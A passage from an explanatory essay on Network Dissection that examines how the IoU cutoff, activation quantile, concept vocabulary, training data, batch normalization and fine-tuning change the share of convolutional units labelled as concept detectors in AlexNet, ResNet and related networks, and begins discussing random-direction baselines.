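A stricter cutoff does not necessarily select more specialised units either. One results page, MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, shows the conv4 layer of an AlexNet after only about 1,100 training iterations, compared with 300,000 for a fully trained baseline. At that stage, 43% of the layer's units already pass the 0.04 cutoff. At least 18 units score about 0.10 or more for grass alone, whereas the trained conv5 layer has 17 units that score this high across all concepts. Grass is usually green and has a fine, even texture, so a unit that simply responds to such patches could score well without distinguishing grass from other green surfaces. IoU measures how well two areas overlap on these particular pictures, so a unit with a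 high value may be responding to something much cruder than its label suggests.

### Does the order of the networks hold?

The results pages also allow a small test of the claim that rankings are stable. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists the scores of a second self-supervised AlexNet. In the table below, network A is the self-supervised network with 60 detectors at 0.04, and network B is the one with 48. All three layers have 256 units. Apart from 0.04, the cutoffs are the points where the published scores round up or down, which makes the counts exact. Each cell gives the number of detectors, followed by the number of unique detectors:

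| IoU cutoff | Places205 | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 171 / 96 | 110 / 26 | 120 / 39 |
| 0.035 | 109 / 67 | 70 / 20 | 66 / 24 |
| 0.04 | 99 / 61 | 60 / 16 | 48 / 21 |
| 0.075 | 27 / 25 | 10 / 2 | 8 / 5 |
| 0.095 | 17 / 15 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

The Places205 network has the most detectors and the most unique detectors at every cutoff. Of the other two networks, B has more unique detectors than A until they tie at a cutoff of 0.095. A has more detectors in total at cutoffs of 0.035 and above, but B has more at 0.025. Many of B's units score just under 0.04, so a lower cutoff adds more detectors to B's count than to A's.

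This result mostly agrees with Bau and colleagues' claim, because they rank networks by unique detectors. Their claim doesn't extend to the labelled share, which is proportional to the number of detectors when the layers are equally wide. At a cutoff of 0.04, A has the larger share (23% against 19%), but at 0.025 B does (47% against 43%).

Even where the cutoff doesn't change the order of the networks, it changes the size of the differences between them. The Places205 network has 1.6 times as many detectors as A at a cutoff of 0.025 and 3.4 times as many at 0.095. A claim that one network has twice as many interpretable units as another is therefore meaningful only at a stated cutoff.

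Data from three AlexNets can't show whether the ranking of architectures is equally stable. When both networks are trained on Places, ResNet-152's share of units labelled with objects is six percentage points higher than AlexNet's, but it is unclear whether this lead would remain at a cutoff of 0.02. The lead may well grow at high cutoffs. Zhou and colleagues report units for buses and airplanes in ResNet and DenseNet with an IoU above 0.25, while the best unit in the recounted AlexNet layer, for cars, reaches 0.19. But we can infer little from a few excellent units about the many near 0.04, which determine most of the share.

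### The activation quantile

The 0.5% quantile affects the share as well, because it fixes $q$ in the formulas above. With the IoU cutoff still at 0.04, a concept can pass only if it covers between 0.04 and 25 times as many pixels as the unit's region. Changing the quantile moves both ends of this range:

| Quantile kept | Smallest concept that can pass | Largest concept that can pass | Precision needed for a concept covering 2% |
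|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004% | 2.5% | 81% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25% | 12% |
| 5% | 0.2% | no limit | 5.4% |

Keeping the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5% would make the test easier for common concepts and harder for rare ones. A unit whose region has a precision of 19% for a concept covering 2% of the pixels scores 0.04 at the original setting. If its precision stayed the same when the region doubled, its score would rise to 0.07. But the added activations are weaker, and some will probably fall on other things. The unit would still pass if its precision stayed at or above 12%.

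We can't predict from the formulas whether the labelled share of a real layer would rise or fall, because that depends on how quickly precision declines as weaker activations enter the region. We could also learn about polysemantic units from this decline, because a larger quantile would start to include a unit's weaker responses to other things.

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% quantile as the activation threshold for the ResNet-18. For a language network in the same study, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, they counted a unit as active whenever its activation was above zero, and they analysed only units active on at least 5% of the 10,000 sentence pairs. In both cases they reported the overlap scores and did not count the units above a cutoff.

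Scores from the two settings are not comparable. One unit in the language network has an IoU of 0.586 with a description that combines several conditions, twice the IoU of the train unit in ResNet-152. The description requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, so it is probably true of most sentence pairs. If a description is true of every pair, the IoU equals the fraction of pairs on which the unit is active. The unit could therefore score near 0.586 by being active on a little over half of the pairs, whatever it responds to. Mu and Andreas class this unit as unclear.

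## How does the list of concepts change the share?

A unit can only get a label that is on the list. In the Places205 AlexNet that MIT CSAIL dissected late in training, 39% of the conv5 units pass the cutoff for matching a concept when the list is all of Broden. If the list contained only objects, the share could be as low as 20%.

### What Broden contains

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", from five existing collections of labelled pictures. A program then added the colour names.

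The collections used different names for the same things, so Network Dissection merged labels that shared a synonym until each class corresponded to one English word. It blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". It also ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", so a black pixel that one collection labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. It left out labels with fewer than ten pictures.

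| Category | Source | Concepts | Average pictures per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | ADE | 468 | 38 |
| Parts | ADE and Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | Computed | 11 | 59,250 |

The concepts in the table add up to 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197. Neither paper explains the difference of 179. The table probably counts some words twice, because it counts each category separately and one word can belong to two of them. A door, for example, can be an object in a room or a part of a car. The discrepancy doesn't affect the labelled share, which is a fraction of the units. It slightly affects the share of the vocabulary that is matched, since the 61 concepts that the Places205 layer matches are 5.1% of 1,197 but 4.4%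 of 1,376.

Merging labels can also change which units count as matching a concept. Broden uses one label for all legs, so a unit that is active only on cat legs covers a smaller part of the concept than it would if "cat leg" were a separate label.

### Concepts that are missing

Bau and colleagues concede that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. The human ratings of AlexNet suggest that Broden is weaker on textures than on objects. Among the conv5 units that people had described as texture units, raters accepted the human phrase for 96% but the dissection label for only 39%. For object units, they accepted 75% of the dissection labels. In conv1, they accepted only 26% of the dissection labels for texture units.

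When the list lacks the concept a unit detects, the unit may still get the label of a related concept. People described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while dissection labeled it "crosswalk". A unit that responds to horizontal lines anywhere would overlap with crosswalks without being specific to them. In such a case, it is correct to count the unit as a detector of one concept, but its label is wrong.

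Gaps in the concept list also affect which units look polysemantic. Bau and colleagues point out a GoogLeNet unit that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on jets and white ellipsoids. They describe these as generalizations of a concept. If the list has "horse" and "dog" but no word for four-legged animals, the first unit appears to respond to two concepts. With the broader word on the list, it might count as a good detector of a single concept. Jets and white ellipsoids are harder to cover with one ordinary word, although "elongated white shape" might describe both.

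### More concepts, more chances to pass

A unit's label depends on its highest score over the list. If $C$ is the list and $C'$ a longer one that contains it, then

$$\max_{c \in C'} \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} \;\ge\; \max_{c \in C} \mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}$$

If the pictures and existing outlines stay the same, adding a concept can only raise the share of labelled units or leave it unchanged, because an unlabelled unit may gain a label and every labelled unit will still have one.

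Pure chance contributes little to this rise. Suppose a unit is active on a fraction $q$ of the pixels and a concept covers a fraction $p$, and the two have nothing to do with each other. They then share about $pq$ of the pixels, and the expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq} \le \min(p, q)$$

With $q$ at 0.005, the overlap expected by chance is at most 0.005, an eighth of the cutoff. Concepts with only a handful of pictures could exceed the cutoff by luck, but even a list of many thousands of common concepts would produce few accidental labels.

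However, real units are usually related to something on the list. A unit that responds to pale, smooth areas near the top of a picture will overlap with "sky", "cloud" and "ceiling" to different degrees, and each concept gives it another chance to reach the 0.04 threshold. The labels added by a longer list are therefore likely to include many partial matches, as well as concepts that the shorter list lacked.

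### Objects alone or all six categories

The best labels in the Places205 AlexNet show how much each category contributes to the share. The table starts with the units whose best label is an object and adds the other categories one by one:

| Categories counted | Detectors | Labelled share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 51 | 20% |
| + parts | 55 | 21% |
| + scenes | 60 | 23% |
| + materials | 62 | 24% |
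| + textures | 98 | 38% |
| + colours | 99 | 39% |

Broden's 47 texture concepts add 36 units, more than the other four additions combined, while its 468 scene concepts add five. So the length of the list matters much less here than whether it includes the kinds of things the layer responds to.

The shares for the shorter lists are minimums, because some of the 36 texture units may also overlap with an object by more than 0.04. Any such units would keep a label if Broden had no textures. An objects-only list would label between 20% and 39% of this layer.

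Colours add only one unit here but more in other networks. The self-supervised AlexNet with 60 detectors has eleven colour units, and without them its share could fall from 23% to 19%.

### Labels from a segmentation model

A longer list normally requires more human outlines, which are expensive. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a separate network that assigns concepts to pixels. This let them dissect a network using photographs that nobody had outlined. The network was a VGG-16 trained on Places365, and the photographs were held out from the same collection.

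| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Drawn by people, except colours | Drawn by a segmentation model, except colours |
| Pictures | Broden | Places365 validation photographs |
| Concepts | 1,197 in six categories | About 1,825 in four categories |
| Activations kept | Top 0.5% | Top 1% |
| IoU cutoff | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The new list has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,823, but the main text gives the total as 1,825. The list has no scenes or textures.

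Most of the parts are halves of objects. For each object, Bau and colleagues added four classes for the top, bottom, left and right half of the box around it. If all 335 objects received all four, the halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, and without them the full list of concepts would have 483 entries, well under half of Broden's total. The halves make it easier for some units to match a concept. A unit active on exactly the upper half of every bed could score about 0.5 for "bed" but close to 1 for "top of bed". In 2017 the group had discarded such positional distinctions when merging the labels.

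In conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, the 512 units match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. That is 93 different concepts, so at least 93 units (18%) match a concept. The true share is higher, because several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", match more than one unit. Bau and colleagues chart the number of units for each concept but do not state the total number of matching units in the text. In conv5_1, two layers earlier, the units match 70 concepts, so the minimum share there is 14%.

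The total of 93 is close to the 96 and 102 concepts that Chormai and colleagues found in the same layer of two VGG-16 networks with the 2017 method, but this is mostly a coincidence. Their networks were trained on ImageNet, and more than a third of their concepts were textures or scenes, which the 2020 list lacks.

The number of colours found also depends on settings other than the concept list. Chormai and colleagues found one colour in each network, while the 2020 count is eight, probably in part because of the activation quantile. A colour that covers a fifth of the pixels is too common to pass at the 2017 quantile, but keeping the top 1% of activations raises its highest possible IoU to 0.05. The count can therefore rise even if the network's colour units are no better.

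Errors in the segmentation model's outlines also affect the scores. The model's average IoU is 54.2% for materials, but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. A unit that perfectly matched the human outlines of an average object would therefore score only about 0.23 against the model's outlines. This is still far above the cutoff, but weaker units could drop below it. The errors could also raise a score if the model and the unit make the same mistake, such as taking a white wall for snow.

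One unit may allow a direct comparison. On the 2017 website, Bau and colleagues list unit 151 of a Places365 VGG-16 as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.150. In the 2020 paper, the airplane detector is unit 150, with an IoU of 0.090. If the network is the same and one numbering starts at one and the other at zero, this unit's score fell by two fifths when the pictures, the outlines and the quantile changed. Despite the lower score, Bau and colleagues could use a simple threshold on the unit's activation to separate ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

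So many settings changed between the 2017 and 2020 counts that we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the vocabulary. To measure that, we need a comparison that uses the same network and changes as little as possible besides the vocabulary.

### One network, several lists

The closest to such a comparison comes from La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. They dissected all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For the outlines they tried three sources:

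- human annotations from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes
- a closed-vocabulary segmentation model, which recognises only the classes of COCO, the collection it learned from
- an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which takes any list of words and assigns one of them to each pixel

These scores are not directly comparable with those of network dissection. Each score covers one of five ranges of a unit's activations, from weakest to strongest. A label could also combine up to three concepts, as in "(cat AND white) OR dog". The reported figures are average IoUs rather than the share of units above a cutoff.

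When the open-vocabulary model used ADE20K's own label names, its average IoU in the strongest range was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for the human outlines. The list was the same in both cases, so this comparison tests only the change from human to machine outlines. In a study, 100 participants rated how well the labels fitted the active regions, and both methods averaged 3.53 out of 5. However, the two methods shared only 56% of their labels in the strongest range. One unit changed from "CD player" to "video player", which hardly matters, but the model also often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. An average score or a labelled share can stay nearly constant while many individual labels change.

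La Rosa and Gilpin then repeated the analysis with a longer version of ADE20K's list, with 847 classes, on 50 randomly chosen units. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average IoU for all 512 units with the standard list, and the second is the average for the 50 units with the longer list. The closed-vocabulary model used COCO's classes both times, so it serves as a control:

| Activation range | Human outlines | Open vocabulary | Closed vocabulary (control) |
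|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 / 0.218 | 0.212 / 0.203 | 0.215 / 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.132 / 0.131 | 0.130 / 0.124 | 0.130 / 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.102 / 0.101 | 0.105 / 0.100 | 0.106 / 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.083 / 0.083 | 0.090 / 0.086 | 0.090 / 0.089 |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 / 0.098 | 0.079 / 0.103 | 0.065 / 0.071 |

The longer list raised the average only in the strongest range, by 0.028 for the human outlines and 0.024 for the open-vocabulary model. The control rose by 0.006, which suggests that the choice of units explains a small part of the increase. With 50 units, the average for the human outlines has a standard error of about 0.011, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect probably appears in this range because the strongest activations tend to correspond to specific objects, and a longer list has more names for those.

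In the other four ranges, the open-vocabulary scores fell slightly. A longer list can lower a score because the model gives each pixel only one word from the list. If "armchair" is added to a list that already has "chair", the model labels some of the "chair" pixels "armchair" instead, and a unit that responds to all chairs is compared with a smaller "chair" region. The rule that a longer list can't reduce the share holds only if the outlines of the concepts already on the list stay the same.

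Changing the pictures along with the labels has a larger effect. La Rosa and Gilpin also tested the 50 units on other collections with human outlines. In the strongest range, the average was 0.098 on ADE20K with the longer list, 0.078 on COCO-Stuff and 0.077 on Pascal-Context. It was only 0.053 on Mapillary Vistas and 0.050 on Cityscapes, which both consist of street scenes. A network trained on 365 kinds of places has probably learned many indoor objects that never appear in a street, so the units for those objects have nothing to match.

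Adding missing concepts can also improve a unit's label without changing the share of units that match a concept. One ResNet-18 unit seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K's list lacks. Both the human and the open-vocabulary outlines gave it the label "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093 for the open-vocabulary outlines. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the new label included them and the score rose. The count stayed the same because the unit would already have passed a cutoff of 0.04.

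### A list made for the task

The vocabulary has the largest effect in a more specialised network, a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species. La Rosa and Gilpin dissected 2,048 of its units using pictures of birds from the same collection. The average IoU in the strongest range was 0.029 (standard deviation 0.014) with COCO's general classes and 0.077 (standard deviation 0.024) with a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts.

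These numbers limit the share of units that can score above 0.04. In any set of scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the fraction at least a distance $d$ above the average is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+d^2)$, and the same limit applies to the fraction at least $d$ below it. Therefore, at most about 62% of the units can reach 0.04 with the general list, and at least about 70% must exceed it with the bird list. The actual difference could be much larger. The segmentation model also changed between the two tests, so the change of list may not explain the whole difference.

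The general list does badly because its most relevant word is too broad. In the strongest range, the labels covered 67% of the active area on average, but the active area covered only 3% of what the labels described. For example, if a unit responds to red wings, its active area lies almost entirely on birds but misses most of the area they occupy. Its IoU with "bird" is therefore low, even though it may detect red wings extremely well.

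The score for the bird list may be too low. Its labels combine overlapping concepts, such as a species and its colour, and the search for the best combination examines only a few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) found that when concepts overlap, 10% to 40% of the labels from this kind of search are not the best available.

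An unsuitable list can also produce high scores. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested the bird network on ADE20K's pictures and human labels, the best matches in the strongest range included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. The pool table score is higher than the 0.293 of the train unit in ResNet-152. They regard these matches as artefacts, because neither object occurs in the bird collection. Alternatively, the network may have first learned from ImageNet, as many bird classifiers do, and kept some response to pool tables. In either case, the match is little help in understanding how the unit tells birds apart. Participants rated the ADE20K labels an average of only 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.30 for those from the bird list.

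## How does training change the share?

Training an AlexNet on photographs of places instead of ImageNet's photographs of objects raises the share of conv5 units that match an object from 19% to 32%. In ResNet-152, the same change lowers the share from 42% to 38%. The number of different objects that units match nearly doubles in AlexNet and rises slightly in ResNet.

Bau and colleagues rank Places365 first among the training sets by number of unique detectors, followed by Places205 and ImageNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba write in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* that, for a given architecture, more object detectors emerge in the network trained on Places. But by their counts, the ImageNet ResNet has 84 more object detectors than the Places ResNet, so for ResNet the claim holds only for unique detectors.

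Dog detectors may account for the reversal. Zhou and colleagues report that "dog" is the most frequent label in both ImageNet networks, while the most frequent label in the Places networks is "water" for AlexNet and "airplane" for ResNet. The chart's scale for the ImageNet ResNet runs to 150, so its tallest bar probably represents more than 100 dog units, which would be more than the network's lead over the Places ResNet. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so telling dogs apart is a large part of the task. Broden has one label for all dogs, so extra units for different breeds raise the number of detectors but not the number of unique detectors.

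### Scenes full of objects, or a test that suits Places?

Bau and colleagues attribute the lead of networks trained on Places to the objects that scenes contain. A kitchen contains a stove, a sink and cabinets, and detectors for these objects help a network distinguish it from a bathroom. A network trained to classify scenes may therefore form detectors for many objects, even though its training labels don't include them.

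Another possible explanation is that Broden resembles Places more than it resembles ImageNet. Many of Broden's labels come from ADE, a collection of scenes, so units that distinguish kinds of animals have fewer labels to match. The bird classifier that La Rosa and Gilpin dissected with a general list of concepts had an extreme form of this problem.

Some evidence from new tasks fits this second explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. Networks with more unique object detectors generally reached higher accuracy. But on some object-centred datasets, the ImageNet ResNet did best, although it has fewer unique object detectors than the Places ResNet. Its last convolutional layer evidently carries useful distinctions that the detector count leaves out. These may be spread across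 several units, since the classifier can combine all the units in the layer.

An older experiment is evidence against the idea that Broden created the lead. Before Broden existed, people described the units of two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the number of object detectors in pool5, a layer that condenses the conv5 maps and keeps the same 256 units. The ImageNet network had 59 (23%) and the Places network had 151 (59%), or 2.6 times as many. Dissection found 1.7 times as many in similar networks.

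The exact ratio is uncertain. The 151 object detectors exceed the 114 object units that Zhou and colleagues later listed for conv5 of a Places205 AlexNet, so the rules for accepting a unit probably differed. An ImageNet unit that people described as an animal's ear would also not count as an object detector. Still, a gap this large, found without Broden, suggests that training on places produces more object detectors, at least in AlexNet.

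The scene explanation also better fits the ranking of Places365 above Places205. Places365 has more classes of scene, and telling more scenes apart may require recognizing more kinds of objects. Resemblance to Broden can't easily explain the ranking, because both sets resemble it about equally. The amount of data can't easily explain it either, because Places365 has fewer photographs (1.6 million against 2.4 million).

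Two more experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first is to dissect the Places and ImageNet networks again on ImageNet's photographs, with a concept list that includes breeds and animal parts. A segmentation model could outline the concepts. If the Places network still matched more different concepts, the resemblance to Broden could not be the main cause. If the ImageNet network matched more, each ranking would mostly reflect how well the list suits the training data.

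The other experiment is to train two networks on the same photographs, one to name the scene and one to name the largest object. Any difference in the count would then come from the task. This would be especially useful for ResNet, where the two counts already differ.

### Training without human labels

A self-supervised network learns from a task that needs no human labels, such as restoring colour to a grey picture or reassembling a shuffled one. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve such networks, eleven based on AlexNet and one on VGG. They found many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors.

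MIT CSAIL's results pages give counts for three of these networks. One learned to predict the sound that accompanies a video frame ("audio"). The other two, "moving" and "egomotion", learned from the motion of the camera. The first two are networks B and A from the comparison of cutoffs, and the third appears in MIT CSAIL's *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The table sets them beside the AlexNet trained on the labels of Places205:

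| conv5, 256 units | Places205 labels | Moving | Audio | Egomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 99 | 60 | 48 | 37 |
| Labelled share | 39% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Unique detectors | 61 | 16 | 21 | 13 |
| Objects | 51 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Textures and colours | 37 | 51 | 37 | 33 |
| Scenes, parts and materials | 11 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The self-supervised networks have about as many texture and colour units as the Places205 network, and "moving" has more. Many of their labels are textures, but their labelled shares are lower mainly because they have so few object units.

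Bau and colleagues propose that units come to represent the concepts the training task requires. The audio network fits this well. People and cars make sounds, and its detectors include two for cars, two for heads and one for hair. Neither camera-motion network has a detector for cars or any body part.

They also cite the colorization network, which forms almost no colour detectors. But this network has to produce colours, so one could equally expect it to have units for "green" or "blue". The more likely reason is that its input is grey. A unit can't respond to a colour that is absent from the input, only to shapes and textures that usually have that colour. The network has a few units related to objects and parts, but some score just below the cutoff. In slides by Zhou and colleagues, its "tree" unit scores 0.039 and its "head" unit 0.038.

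The networks in this comparison differ in more than their training task. The self-supervised ones learned from different pictures, and some use a modified AlexNet. They also all predate contrastive training, in which a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, and CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text. Their bias towards textures may not carry over to these later methods.

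Captions can also serve as training labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO photographs with five captions each, feeding its features to a second network that wrote a sentence about the picture. Many object detectors emerged in the last convolutional layer. Since captions usually name objects, this again fits the idea that the training task influences which concepts units detect. But the group did not dissect a ResNet-18 trained another way, so we can't tell how much the captions contributed.

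### Random weights, dropout and batch normalization

Bau and colleagues trained several variants of their Places205 AlexNet, varying other training choices while keeping the data and task fixed. They show the resulting counts only as bars in a chart.

Three variants that started from new random weights reached nearly the same accuracy, about 50.0%, and had similar numbers of detectors and of unique detectors. The count therefore depends little on the starting weights, which makes larger differences between single networks easier to trust. The paper does not give the spread among the repeats, so it is less clear how large a difference must be to be trusted.

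Another variant was trained without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. In this AlexNet, dropout applied only to the fully connected layers, which come after conv5. Removing it still changed what the conv5 units detect, giving more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2%. The gain in texture detectors partly offsets the loss of object detectors, so the labelled share may change less than the mix of labels.

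The largest effect came from batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each unit's activations during training so their average and spread stay steady. The network trained with it had the highest accuracy of the variants, 50.5%, but markedly fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues cite this result as a warning that accuracy and interpretability are separate properties.

"Network Dissection" suggests that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, which would make it easier for the network to mix the units of a layer during training. The concepts might still be in the layer, but spread over combinations of units. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not test it. Strictly speaking, whitening also removes the correlations between units, whereas batch normalization treats each unit separately.

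Batch normalization's rescaling can't lower the count directly, because dissection gives each unit its own activation threshold. If batch normalization is responsible for the lower count, it must lead the network to learn different filters.

ResNet-152, which has the most unique detectors of any network in the comparison, uses batch normalization throughout. So does DenseNet-161, which ranks second. Batch normalization therefore doesn't necessarily make a network uninterpretable. This doesn't refute the AlexNet result, because both networks are also much deeper and wider than AlexNet and might have had even more detectors without batch normalization. VGG-16 would be a good test case, since TorchVision offers it with and without batch normalization.

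### When detectors appear

Bau and colleagues report that detectors for objects and parts begin to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training iterations of 256 images each. That is about 2.6 million images, slightly more than one pass through Places205.

Some labels appear long before iteration 10,000. Zhou and colleagues followed a conv5 unit that was already detecting snowy mountains at iteration 2,446, and conv4 had many grass units after about 1,100 iterations. The 10,000-iteration figure probably marks when the number of different objects and parts starts to climb.

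MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows conv5 halfway between the late stage and the start of training. For conv3, MIT CSAIL's *76/384 units covering 30 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* and MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* give an earlier and a later count:

| Layer | Iterations | Detectors | Labelled share | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
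| conv3 | 27,396 | 76 of 384 | 20% | 30 |
| conv3 | 300,818 | 101 of 384 | 26% | 38 |
| conv5 | 12,164 | 88 of 256 | 34% | 29 |
| conv5 | 1,200,818 | 102 of 256 | 40% | 64 |
| conv5 | 2,400,818 | 99 of 256 | 39% | 61 |

The group continued training far beyond the baseline's 300,000 iterations. Between 1.2 million and 2.4 million iterations, the number of detectors in conv5 and the number of unique detectors each fell by three. Longer training evidently doesn't raise the share towards 100%.

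At 12,164 iterations, conv5 already has 49 object detectors, close to its final 51. But these match only 16 different objects, and 32 of the detectors are for grass, sky, road, ceiling or water, which tend to fill large, fairly uniform areas. Over the rest of training, texture detectors increase from 24 to 36 and scene detectors fall from 12 to 5. Ten of the 12 early scene detectors are for snowy mountains.

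In the lists, 18 units pass the cutoff at the end of training with the label "tree", "grass", "road", "car" or "mountain". Thirteen of them already had the same best label at 12,164 iterations, although two of those scored too low to count. The best car detector, unit 74, went from an IoU of 0.09 to 0.19. According to Zhou and colleagues, it detected roads before it detected cars.

Bau and colleagues found no evidence that units move from one category to another during training, for example by detecting a texture before an object. This seems right in general, but unit 249 changed from the scene "mountain snowy" to the object "tree", and unit 138 changed from "mountain snowy" to the object "mountain". Unit 138's concept barely changed, although Broden puts the two labels in different categories.

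### Retraining on the other dataset

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet on Places365, then did the reverse with an AlexNet trained on Places. Of the 256 conv5 units, 139 (54%) kept their concept when the network moved from ImageNet to Places, and 135 (53%) did in the other direction. Since both figures are out of all 256 units, they probably include many units whose best label scores below 0.04.

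The number of unique object detectors dropped and then rose steadily in the network switched to Places, while it declined slowly in the network switched to ImageNet. The architecture stayed the same and each network continued from its existing weights, so this is good evidence that the training set causes the difference between Places and ImageNet. Because Broden supplied the labels both times, the result doesn't show whether the cause is the scenes or Broden.

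The new labels often make sense for the new task. Two dog units became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in Places categories such as pasture and corral. In the other direction, several units became dog detectors. Other changes look stranger. For example, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and its best label switched to "white" and "crystalline" along the way.

Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed on the way from ImageNet to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

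| What the two concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

For 96 of the 117 units (82%), the old and new concepts have a similar shape, texture or colour, so fine-tuning seems to reuse a visual pattern more often than it replaces one. The unit that went from white dogs to waterfalls may have responded to white, rough-textured things all along, and further training may have changed which of them activated it most. If so, "dog" accurately described its strongest responses on Broden's pictures but was too narrow for the pattern it had learned.

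## Would random directions score as well as units?

In the conv5 layer of AlexNet, random directions score much worse than units. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, the number of different concepts with a match fell by 80%. But in some layers of newer networks, random mixtures match concepts as often as units do, or more often.

Each unit is tested against 1,197 concepts and needs to match only one to be labelled, so the share of labelled units needs to be compared with the share for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. In the Places205 AlexNet, 39% of units are labelled. If 39% of random directions also matched a concept, that result would not be specific to units.

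A direction in a layer is a set of weights, one for each unit, and its activation is the weighted sum of the units' activations. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues claimed that random directions look just as meaningful as units. They drew random weights, found the held-out pictures with the largest weighted sums, and looked at what those pictures had in common. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top pictures for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with ImageNet photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

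Szegedy and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, however, and looked only at the few that activated each direction most. They note that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the pictures. Similar pictures produce similar activations, so the pictures that activate almost any direction most may resemble each other, even if most examples of the concept they seem to share don't activate that direction strongly.

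### How much overlap comes from luck

If a unit and a concept are unrelated, their expected IoU is at most 0.005 at the original activation quantile, an eighth of the cutoff. But an unrelated unit can score above this average. Activations and objects both form patches, so a single chance overlap adds many shared pixels at once. Dissection also keeps only the best match among many concepts, so the unit needs a high score by chance with only one of them.

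Broden's textures show how much this matters. There are 47 of them with 140 pictures each on average, or about 6,580 pictures if each has one texture. In an extreme case, a unit's active area would fill 33 whole pictures (0.5%) chosen at random. The average texture would get 0.7 of these pictures, for an IoU of 0.004. The texture with the most hits will most often have three, for an IoU of 0.018, which is more than four times the average but less than half the cutoff. To pass, the unit would need seven pictures of the same texture, which would happen to about one such unit in 4,000.

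Chance alone explains very few labels. Regularities in pictures pose a harder problem, because a filter that merely responds to brightness will overlap with "sky" far more often than it would by chance.

A significance test doesn't solve this problem. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) raises the concern that the small IoU scores from dissection may be random, and offers a different measure with a p-value. The measure is the probability that a random example of the concept activates the unit more than a random example without it. A low p-value makes it unlikely that the unit and the concept are unrelated, but the brightness filter would pass this test for "sky" too. If researchers pick the best concept from a long list, they also have to correct for that choice, because at the usual 5% level a unit unrelated to anything would pass for about 60 of 1,197 concepts.

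An untrained network would be a better baseline, because its filters respond to brightness, colour and edges without having learned any concepts. Bau and colleagues tested an AlexNet with random weights, but neither the original paper nor the extended one states its score in the text. In MIT CSAIL's early dissection of the Places205 AlexNet, 34% of the conv5 units already pass the cutoff, not far below the final 39%. Without the untrained network's score, we can't tell how much of that share was there before training.

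### Rotating AlexNet's conv5

The rotation experiment keeps the trained network but replaces a layer's units with random directions. Bau and colleagues reasoned that if most directions in the layer match a concept, this should change which concepts appear but not how many. If training instead lines concepts up with individual units, the number should fall.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position in a picture, they multiplied the list of 256 activations, $f(x)$, by the same random rotation matrix $Q$, drawn with every rotation equally likely. Each of the 256 new channels is a weighted sum of all the old units at that position. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and no single unit dominates.

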